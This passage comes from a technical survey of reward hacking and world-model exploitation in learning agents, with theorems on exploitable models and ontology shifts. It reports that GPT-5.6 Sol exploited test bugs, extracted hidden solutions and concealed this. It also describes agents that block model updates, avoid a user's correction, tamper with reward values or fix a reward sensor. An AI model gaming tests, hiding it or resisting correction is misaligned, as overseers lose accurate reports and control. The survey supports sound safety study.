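| *StarCraft II* | Let enemies recover their shields, then damaged them again | The reward counted damage that enemies could undo | Not if it still counted all damage |
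| Robot hand | Hovered between the camera and the object | The evaluator saw the scene from only one angle | Yes, if the mapping correctly read whether the hand held the object |

In the first three cases the reward came from the game's own records, so it failed even though no sensor or belief was wrong. The boat scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, although it repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats. A more accurate internal state would not have changed which actions earned points.

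The *StarCraft II* case shows how a seemingly sensible measure of progress can make finishing the task less attractive. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a 50-point shield that recovers. Destroying the enemy gives a reward of 150 once. Wearing down the shield and letting it recover gives 50 each time, so four rounds give 200, and the agent can still destroy the enemy afterwards. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator, which is a fault in the environment rather than the reward.

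Designers often use such measures because the real goal gives an agent too little to learn from. In *NetHack*, the goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success would give them no useful signal. The designer of a belief-based reward may face the same choice. Rewarding a robot for each room it believes it has cleaned gives it more to learn from than rewarding it only for a clean house, but could also lead it to make rooms dirty in order to clean them again.

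Of these cases, a belief-based reward most directly addresses the robot hand. A model that tracked the hand and the object in three dimensions could have represented the gap between them. The researchers instead added visual cues that helped people judge depth. This fixed the problem, but the reward still depended on what the evaluators saw. Dharna and colleagues also mention a system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, although the game gives much less control over observations.

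Rewards that depend on several learning systems can also be gamed. In a method called PAIRED, one system creates challenges for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. This system earns reward when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, which is meant to produce challenges that are hard but possible. In a version for robot control, the system could change the forces on a robot while an agent was controlling it. It appeared to detect which agent was in control, and then made the task easy for the antagonist and very hard for the protagonist. The researchers never established exactly how it told the agents apart. Something similar could happen with a belief-based reward if the encoder trains on the same reward as the policy.

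These collections can't show how common gaming is, because people record cases that surprise them and rarely record uneventful training runs. They are more useful as a list of faults to look for. Accurate beliefs would help in the robot hand case, but not in any of the three games.

### Gaming task scores in 2026

Current language models also game tests, sometimes so often that the results become hard to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

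GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither estimate reliable. Even the lower one depends on how well METR detects cheating, because undetected cheating that succeeds still counts as a success.

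METR was evaluating a finished model, not training it on the test scores. The result shows that a current model can find and use faults in a task's scoring. It is not direct evidence about rewards computed from latent states, because the tests scored the model's work on the tasks. It still matters when checking a belief-based reward against a task score, because the agent may have gamed that score too.

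## How optimisation finds errors in the world model

Even if a reward mapping scores every latent state correctly, an agent can choose a bad plan when the world model wrongly predicts that the plan will end in a high-scoring state. An agent that compares many plans tends to find such errors, just as it finds errors in the reward mapping.

### A correct mapping and a wrong forecast

Suppose the cleaning robot's mapping always returns 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. The robot can sweep, or it can drive over the dirt at full speed. Its world model correctly predicts that sweeping works with probability 0.80. It also predicts that driving over the dirt removes it with probability 0.95, although this never works. The robot therefore drives over the dirt. The designer would be happy if the prediction came true, so the mapping needs no correction.

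To find out which part is at fault, the designer can have the robot carry out the plan and then look at the floor. If the encoder's latent state for the new images gets a low reward, the world model predicted wrongly. If that state gets a high reward but a person finds dirt, the fault is in the encoder or the mapping.

When the environment delivers the reward, a false forecast brings the agent only imagined reward. A belief-based reward can give the agent real reward for the same mistake. Suppose the robot drives over the dirt and leaves the room without looking back. Its belief about the floor now depends on the world model's prediction, and the mapping rewards the robot for a floor that is probably clean. The robot also has little reason to go back and check, because its model gives a 95 percent chance that the floor is clean.

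Optimisation can find the model's errors even when they are random. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 0.5, and the model's estimates of them have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.75. With 10,000 such plans, it will appear to be worth about 0.89. The larger search increases the overestimate even though the model is no worse. If the plans also differ in their true worth, the agent can end up choosing an overrated plan over a better one.

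### Monsters that never fired

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a longer account of the work described earlier, gives the details of the experiment with the shooting game *Take Cover*. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs at the agent, and the score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

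The researchers built the agent much as they had for the car-racing game, with an encoder, a recurrent network and a small controller. This time the network also predicted whether the agent would die in the next frame, so it could replace the game entirely. An evolutionary method tried many versions of the controller inside this imitation of the game and built new ones from those that survived longest. The researchers then tested the trained controller in the real game.

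In early trials, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent could move so that it disappeared. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also had access to the network's memory, like a player who can read the internal state of the game's software, which made it easier to find moves that manipulated the model. The reward itself was sound, because the designers did want the agent to survive.

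To make the imitation harder to exploit, the researchers adjusted a setting called the temperature. The network's distribution for the next state combined several bell curves, which could stand for distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The temperature controls how randomly the imitation chooses among the possible next states. At a low temperature it nearly always picks a likely one. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no apparent reason. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and obtained these average scores, with the spread across runs:

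| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent had an almost perfect score in the world model but did slightly worse than random in the real game. At that temperature, the model never switched to the possibility in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored well without a clever exploit, so the agent had nothing to learn from training. With the vanishing fireballs, by contrast, the agent's own movements caused the error that kept it alive.

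At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the imitation, which had become the harder of the two. The researchers could not have chosen this temperature from the imitation's scores, which fall steadily as the temperature rises. Scores in the real game rise and then fall, so finding the best temperature required testing the agent there. The imitation was still inaccurate at 1.15 and failed to keep track of the number of monsters, but the agent solved the task despite these errors.

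### A policy that stopped fighting

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes a policy that failed in a similar way inside a much more elaborate learned model. The model imitates a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. It tracks 206 units, and the policy practised in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with 16 for DreamerV3. Kieto tested each new version of the policy in the real game against a fixed opponent.

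Two training runs repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model followed the collapse, and the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for safe ways of gaining experience, and the reward function penalised deaths, so avoiding fights scored well in imagination.

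The world model predicted the rate of tower falls correctly for the kind of games it had trained on, but in the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as actually happened. After 200 steps, its errors in the health of heroes and towers were larger than if it had predicted no change.

Kieto then trained the model on the policy's games as well, which reduced the overestimate of tower falls from 79 to 16 percent. To measure how this affected the win rate, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained the same starting policy in each. The policies from the old model won 49.0 percent of their real games, and those from the new model won 58.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Since the rest of the training was the same, the model's errors must account for the difference.

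The best policy came from a longer run that also kept it close to earlier versions that had done well in real games. It won 70.2 percent of its games from one side of the map and none from the other, where the opponent also won none when it played against itself. The policy's style may still reflect the model's errors. Heroes died only 42 percent as often in the model as in the real game, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto presents this link as an inference. The policy had already played in much the same style before the model was retrained on its games, which counts against the simplest version of that inference.

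This is a single-author report on one game and one opponent, and it doesn't test a reward on learned latent states. It is useful here because the model received the full game state, with no encoder that could have lost information.

### Grasps that succeed only on video

World models for robots often generate video, and their errors tend to make robots look more successful than they are. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the model generates a successful grasp but the real robot fails. According to the paper, such errors grow partly because the model builds each new frame on frames it generated earlier, so small mistakes accumulate. Training also makes the policy's actions less like those in the recordings the model learned from. A separate network rewards the generated frames, and even if it recognises grasps perfectly, it can reward one that would never happen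 in reality.

Jiang and colleagues compared training methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The starting policy, which had learned from very few demonstrations, succeeded 40.5 percent of the time. An earlier method that trains in imagination raised this to 50.9 percent, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8 percent. Their method reached 69.5 percent overall and 35.8 percent on the longest tasks. It starts some imagined runs close to the difficult moments, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. In recordings of a real robot, *Rollback* (2026) found that the image error of a fixed world model was 1.9 times as large in the last quarter of a run as in the first.

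In a test in *DreamTrue* (2026), people judged the imagined outcomes, which separates wrong forecasts from wrong scoring. World models generated videos for 240 action sequences from four robot policies, and the researchers compared the annotators' verdicts with what happened in the simulator. The baseline model often showed a completed task after a grasp that had failed. On the researchers' fitted line, a true success rate of 10 percent would appear as about 18 percent. Their improved model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. It also ranked the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.937, where 1 is perfect. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found a similar bias towards success in both models it compared.

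Planning with latent states can go wrong in the same way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tests whether more searching improves the result by carrying out the current plan after every round of a search. It cites an earlier case from Boney and colleagues in which the true return fell from round to round while the predicted return stayed high. It reports a similar divergence when the cross-entropy method searches with LeWM, the latent model described earlier. Clipping the actions to prevent extreme values removed only some of the bad plans.

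In the Dreamer 4 study, Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside different world models of *Minecraft*. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of another model, Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that the player hadn't built. An agent rewarded for buildings could learn in that model to place a few blocks and wait. Dreamer 4's model avoided this error. But the player was trying to do the tasks properly, and an optimiser might find faults that such a player wouldn't.

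### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

These cases suggest that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If a world model overestimates every policy's success rate by 10 percentage points, the best policy still ranks first. But if two policies have true success rates of 50 and 51 percent, a model whose errors never exceed 2 points can rank them in the wrong order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by rankings. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) its expected total in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

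J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The cleaning robot's model meets this definition. Sweeping is truly worth 0.80 and driving over the dirt is worth 0, but under the model their values are 0.80 and 0.95. Skalse and colleagues used the same kind of reversal to define hackable rewards, but in their definition the reward function changes in a fixed environment, whereas here only the predictions change.

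A model that values every policy equally is not exploitable by this definition, because it never prefers a worse policy to a better one. Ha and Schmidhuber's imitation came close to this at the lowest temperature, where no monster ever fired. A designer therefore needs to check that a model can tell good policies from bad ones and that it doesn't rank the bad ones higher.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

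The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with all its slight variations. A world model is exploitable on such a set unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in the real environment, or all have equal value in one of the two.

The proof concerns the effect of small changes in a policy's action probabilities. Suppose that raising p, the probability of sweeping in the kitchen, increases the true value at a rate of 1, while raising q, the probability of driving fast over dirt in the hall, has no effect on it. In the world model, the two rates are 0.8 and 0.6. If the robot raises p by 0.05 and lowers q by 0.10, the true value rises by 0.05, but the predicted value changes by 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The true and predicted values therefore rank the old and new policies in opposite orders.

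A step like this exists wherever the true value and the predicted value increase fastest in different directions. To avoid a reversal, the two directions would have to agree at every policy in the open subset. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so the value functions cannot agree in one small region and disagree elsewhere. The paper proves that a model with no reversals in the subset would have to rank all policies correctly.

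As with hackable rewards, limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. However, the theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is. In the example, the two policies differ by only 0.05, and most designers would not mind an error that small.

### Choosing from a short list

A designer could limit the agent to a finite list of policies, such as ten that engineers have already inspected. The corrected theorem described earlier guarantees that such a list has a safe proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, but no such guarantee holds for world models.

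The paper's counterexample has two states and two actions. In each state, one action is correct and earns a reward of 1. The list of policies contains one that is always right, one that is always wrong, and one that is right in only one of the states. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 10 and the second earns 0, wherever the actions lead. The third earns between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on how much time it spends in the state where it is right. The three policies therefore have the same order under every possible world model, so no safe model gives a different order.

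This is harmless for the task in the example, where even a very bad model identifies the best policy. It matters because the reassuring theorem about rewards doesn't carry over. Other short lists of policies allow reversals, as the robot's choice between sweeping and driving fast shows. The paper leaves open which tasks and lists allow a world model that differs from reality without reversing any ranking. A designer with ten policies would probably learn more by trying each one in the real environment.

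### Redescribing a wrong forecast as a wrong reward

When a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward in a correctly modelled environment could also have caused the reversal. The proof constructs such a reward for the case where the real environment favours π and the world model favours π′. The reward for each action in each state is how often π′ takes that action in that state in the real environment, with later steps discounted, minus the same count for π. Under this reward, π′ scores higher than π.

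For the robot, this reward would be positive for driving over dirt at speed and negative for sweeping. An agent that received it would make the same mistake even with a perfect world model. But the construction reproduces only one reversal, and someone has to know which two policies the model has reversed. Designers therefore can't use it as a general way to fix a bad model by adjusting the reward, though they can sometimes compensate for a known error. Kieto, for example, halved the reward for gaining experience because the imitation gave out too much of it.

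Some faults in a reward mapping can't be described as faults in the world model, so improving the model won't remove them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing the left-hand button and the proxy reward is 1 for pressing the right-hand one, whatever state the agent is in. An agent trained on the proxy will press the wrong button every time. But if the agent has the true reward, no error in its world model can make the right-hand button look better, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens next.

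### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Small reversals matter little, so the paper also gives a definition that counts only those larger than a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy is better than another by more than ε in the real environment but worse by more than ε in the model. Whether this can happen depends on the model's error δ, defined below, and on how far ahead the agent plans. The usual measure of planning distance is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

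For rewards between 0 and 1, reversals larger than ε are impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The paper calls this the safe horizon. If the designer tolerates a reversal of 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
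| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Reducing the error by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If the formula applied to DreamerV3, the error would have to be below about 0.000009 for that horizon to be safe.

The formula follows from a limit on how much the model can misjudge any one policy. With effective horizon h, the predicted and true values differ by at most

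B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal larger than ε requires the model's errors in evaluating the two policies to total more than 2ε, so at least one of those errors must exceed ε. Such a reversal is impossible if B is at most ε. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working, and at each step it chooses between two ramps. One is safe, and on the other the robot has a 1 percent chance of falling and breaking for good. Always taking the safe ramp is worth 11, and always taking the dangerous one is worth 10. If the model confuses the two ramps, it swaps these values, even though none of its probabilities is off by more than 0.01. So no formula that uses only ε and δ can guarantee a longer safe horizon.

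Most errors do less damage than this. The paper works through several problems with three states and γ = 0.9. One model with an error of 0.14 caused no reversal, although the formula allows one of up to 5.58. Another had an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while a third had a smaller error, 0.64, but a largest reversal of 4.35. The size of the reversal depends on which predictions are wrong as well as by how much.

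### Why the model's error is hard to measure

The formula measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. If sweeping actually cleans the floor with probability 0.80 and the model predicts 0.85, the probabilities of a clean and a dirty floor are each off by 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. The total variation distance is also the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event.

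The δ in the formula is the largest such distance over all states and actions. If the robot's model is perfect except that it predicts a 95 percent chance that driving over dirt removes it, δ is 0.95 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is about two steps. This one bad prediction determines the safe horizon even if the robot could almost never act on it.

Tests usually measure the average error on recorded data, which can be tiny even when the largest error is huge. Kieto's model looked accurate on its original recordings because they contained few of the situations that the trained policy learned to reach. Measuring the largest error would require trying every action in every state, including unrecorded ones.

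Testing the model's prediction for even a single state and action can take many trials. Suppose the model predicts that an accident never happens. A tester would need about 30,000 accident-free trials to be 95 percent confident that the true probability is below 0.0001. A designer can rarely run that many trials on a real robot, and some of the actions may be dangerous to try even once.

### From finite problems to latent states

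These results, like the theorems about hackable rewards, assume finitely many states and an agent that observes the state fully. Applying them to a learned latent state is an extrapolation, and the safe horizon is especially hard to transfer.

Suppose an action always sets one entry of the latent state to 0.500, and the model always predicts 0.501. The error may be harmless, but the true and predicted distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible. The formula then gives a safe horizon of only two steps for ε = 1. To be useful for latent states, the formula would need a distance that treats 0.500 and 0.501 as nearly the same.

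A compressed state may also have no single correct distribution to compare with the model's. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a clean house and a house with dirt under the rug, the result of lifting the rug depends on which house it is. The true probability of finding dirt then varies with how the robot reached that state, so no δ computed from the latent state alone can describe the error.

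The claim that exploitation is unavoidable may also not hold when a network chooses the actions. The theorem behind it requires an open subset of policies, which means the agent must be able to adjust its action probabilities in each state independently. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had only 1,088 parameters, far too few to do this for every situation in the game, so the theorem may not apply to the policies it can represent. Those policies still aren't necessarily safe, because reversals occur even in the paper's three-state examples, where a single number determines the whole policy.

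### Whether a learner finds the error

Even if a reversal exists, training may not lead the agent to it. Both policies might be so poor that the agent never considers either, or the reversal might be too small to matter. Training can also stop before the agent finds the error.

In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent that plans with a learned latent model apparently found no serious error in it. The researchers compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the agent could correct for a wrong prediction as soon as it saw the result, because it looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. They also note that their models for other tasks may be less accurate.

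Replanning helps only if the agent can recover from the first step of a bad plan and its observations reveal the error. It would help a robot that drives over dirt and then looks at the floor, but not one that has just fallen off a ramp.

A close match between predicted and actual returns also covers only the plans that the agent carried out. If the model wrongly predicts that the best plan will fail, the agent never tries that plan, so the comparison can't reveal the error.

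## What happens when the world model or the reward mapping keeps changing

Training a world model on new experience corrects many of its wrong predictions. It can also change what the entries of the latent state mean, so that a fixed reward mapping starts to reward something else, as the dispute over LeCun's fixed cost showed.

### The same numbers with a different meaning

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. One predictive model represents 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 as the belief state (0.9, 0.1). Another model, which further training or the agent's own tampering might produce, represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 is a clean floor, state 2 is a dirty floor, and the reward mapping returns the first entry of the belief state.

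| Confidence that the floor is clean | Old belief state | Old reward | New belief state | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 10% | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

With the old model, the robot got the most reward by cleaning, but with the new one it gets the most by spreading dirt. Everitt and colleagues call this "time inconsistency" because the agent's preferred behaviour changes over time even though the environment hasn't.

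Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because both models predict equally well. Someone could swap two entries in every latent state, adjust the networks that use them, and get exactly the same predictions, so training for accurate prediction doesn't determine what each entry represents. A complete swap would be obvious from the robot's behaviour. But if the entries shifted a little with each round of training, the robot might clean slightly less each week, and its owner might not notice for a long time.

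A swap loses no information, so the designer can repair the reward by swapping the entries back. This doesn't work if the new model divides the world into different states.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

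An agent whose utility depends only on its observations never has this problem, because the form of its observations stays the same when its world model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because a reward signal only stands in for the changes in the world that designers care about, and an agent may manipulate the signal. He would rather have a programmer write the utility function for one model that people understand, and have it translated automatically into every other model the agent might adopt.

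His method uses a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s′, it gives a probability φ(s | s′) for every old state s. The translated utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U₁(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) U₀(s)

To find a good φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. Each has a transition matrix Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probability of each next state, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. He also fits a map ψ in the opposite direction, from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair of maps that make these approximations as close as possible:

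- ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

Read from right to left, the product ψT₀ˣφ translates a new state into old states, predicts the effect of the action with the old model, and translates the result back. The result should be about the same as the new model's prediction. The other approximations apply the same test to predictions in the old model and to the observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a model's own probability for an outcome and q is the probability obtained through translation. The divergence is 0 if p and q always agree, and large if q is tiny for an outcome where p is high. A search then adjusts φ and ψ to reduce the total divergence.

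### The corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

No map can make the two models match exactly, because crossing the corridor now takes four steps instead of three. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. The best result was the following φ, in which each column shows how one new place corresponds to the old ones:

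| Old place | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Translated utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as de Blanc thought most plausible beforehand. The new middle place maps to about half old place 2 and half old place 3. If the old goal had been to stand in place 3, the translated utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to the place next to the right end.

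The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Stepping right from new place 3 always takes the agent to place 4, but a prediction made by translating into the old model and back gives place 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. This error does no harm here because the goal concerns an end of the corridor that the agent can recognise by sight. A goal that depended on the middle places would be translated less accurately.

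### What the map can miss

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous states, time steps of different lengths, and changes to the agent's sensors or motors. The search also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so an agent that stopped at a worse one might end up with a different goal.

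Readers raised further doubts in a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. Another thought it was premature to look for an algorithm, because changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems. The corridor example doesn't settle either point, since its right answer is obvious.

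A more basic limitation is that the fit doesn't depend on what the designer wants. It compares only transitions and observations, whereas the bisimulations described earlier also require equal rewards. If a clean house and a house with dirt under the rug always look and behave the same, confusing them doesn't make the fit any worse, even if the old utility function distinguished them.

The translated utility also can't express a preference about something the old model left out. Suppose the old model records only whether the floor is clean, and the new one also records whether cleaning has left bleach on it. Both kinds of clean floor correspond to the same old state, so both get a utility of 1. A family with a crawling baby would prefer the floor without bleach, but the old utility function and the two models' transitions contain no information about that preference.

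Finer measurements can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the old model records dirt in whole grams, with a utility of −1 for each gram, and the new one records tenths of a gram. If φ rounds to the nearest gram, reducing the dirt from 1.4 grams to 0.6 doesn't increase the robot's utility. A map that treats 1.4 grams as 1 gram with probability 0.6 and 2 grams with probability 0.4 gives a sensible utility of −1.4. De Blanc's method allows such a map because it uses probabilities, but the fit doesn't guarantee one.

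### When a translation must exist

Later work covers which variables carry over when the model changes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two models that make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a variable in one model must be a function of the variables in the other.

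For example, X₁ and X₂ could be pictures from cameras at opposite ends of a room, and the variable could be whether the ceiling lamp is on. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the state of the lamp is known, one picture gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either picture alone is enough to tell whether the lamp is on.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if another model makes the same predictions and its latent variables meet the mediation condition, those variables determine the natural latent. The other model's variables have to account for all the information the two pictures share, which includes the state of the lamp, so they must determine that state.

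The redundancy condition is also necessary. Suppose only the first picture showed the lamp. Another model could then use the second picture as its latent variable. This would meet the mediation condition, since a picture gives no further information about itself, but you couldn't tell from it whether the lamp was on. The theorem holds approximately, so if each picture leaves only slight doubt about the lamp, the other model's variables leave only slight doubt too.

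A designer could therefore try to attach the reward to natural latents, because a later model would still contain the information. This only works if the new model makes the same predictions about the chosen observations, and an ontological crisis often begins when the old predictions turn out to be wrong. In the corridor, the old model predicts that three steps from the left end lead to the right end, while the new one predicts that they lead somewhere between the two ends. The designer would have to choose observations for which both models make the same predictions.

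Many important facts also fail the redundancy condition. For example, dirt under a rug may show up in only one possible observation, the view under the lifted rug. Wentworth and Lorell note that some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, so the designer still has to find it.

### Planning for a future self with a different model

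An agent that expects its model to change may try to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues compare two designs that judge future outcomes by the agent's present model and reward mapping. The "TI-considering" design (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that a later version of the agent will choose its actions using the later model. The "TI-ignoring" design plans as if the agent will choose every future action using its present model.

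Suppose the cleaning robot has ten steps left, and its present mapping gives a reward of 1 for each step with a clean floor. After the first step, an update will swap the entries of its belief state, and the fixed mapping will then lead it to keep the floor dirty. The robot can use the first step either to clean the floor or to block the update. If it blocks the update, it can still have the floor clean for the remaining nine steps.

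| Plan | Value if the robot considers its later behaviour | Value if it ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and allow the update | 1 | 10 |
| Block the update, then clean | 9 | 9 |

The TI-considering robot blocks the update. It would have no reason to block it if it expected the designer to correct the mapping at the same time, because allowing the update would then be worth 10. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent can protect its objective either by preserving its model or by making sure its reward function changes to match.

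The TI-ignoring robot allows the update because it wrongly expects to keep cleaning. If nobody corrects the mapping, the floor will be clean for one step and dirty for nine. This design removes the agent's motive to interfere, but the designer is responsible for keeping the reward correct.

A changing reward function raises the same issue. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1 by stepping on two tiles. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues conclude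 that the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Designers may make this choice without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a learning method that evaluates the actions the agent will take, may naturally be TI-considering. Methods such as Q-learning, which evaluate the best available action whether or not the agent will take it, may naturally be TI-ignoring.

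### The assumptions behind the two designs

For an agent with belief-based rewards, these results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose instead that a screen displays the robot's beliefs and that its owner vacuums whenever the screen shows dirt. A later model that always showed dirt would lead to cleaner floors, as judged by the robot's present model, so even a TI-ignoring robot would have a reason to alter its model.

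The reward function has to be private too if the agent might change it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that alters its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. They also assume that the reward for a future state depends only on that state, not on the reward function in force at the time. For TI-considering agents, they assume that the reward function gives no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction. Similarly, a TI-ignoring agent has to plan as if later versions of itself won't use changes in the model as evidence.

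Even if all these assumptions hold and the agent does not alter its world model, the meaning of the model's belief states can still change if developers keep training it.

### Treating reward as evidence

A designer who isn't sure of the right reward may want the agent to keep learning what to value, but the agent can then influence what it learns. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter address this problem by treating each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function.

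The agent has two sets of beliefs, B about what will happen and C about what is valuable. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of then receiving reward r. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. When the sensor works, the reward in state s equals u(s), so C implies its own probability for each reward, C(r | s), which is the total probability of all utility functions with u(s) = r.

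Without a further restriction, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. After receiving reward r in state s, it rejects every utility function that doesn't give s a value of r. So its expected utility is r, regardless of how it got the reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that has two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The first has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to a loss, and the second has probability 1/3 and assigns 1 to a loss. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. That reading rules out the first function, which is the correct one, so the agent concludes that it has achieved a utility of 1.

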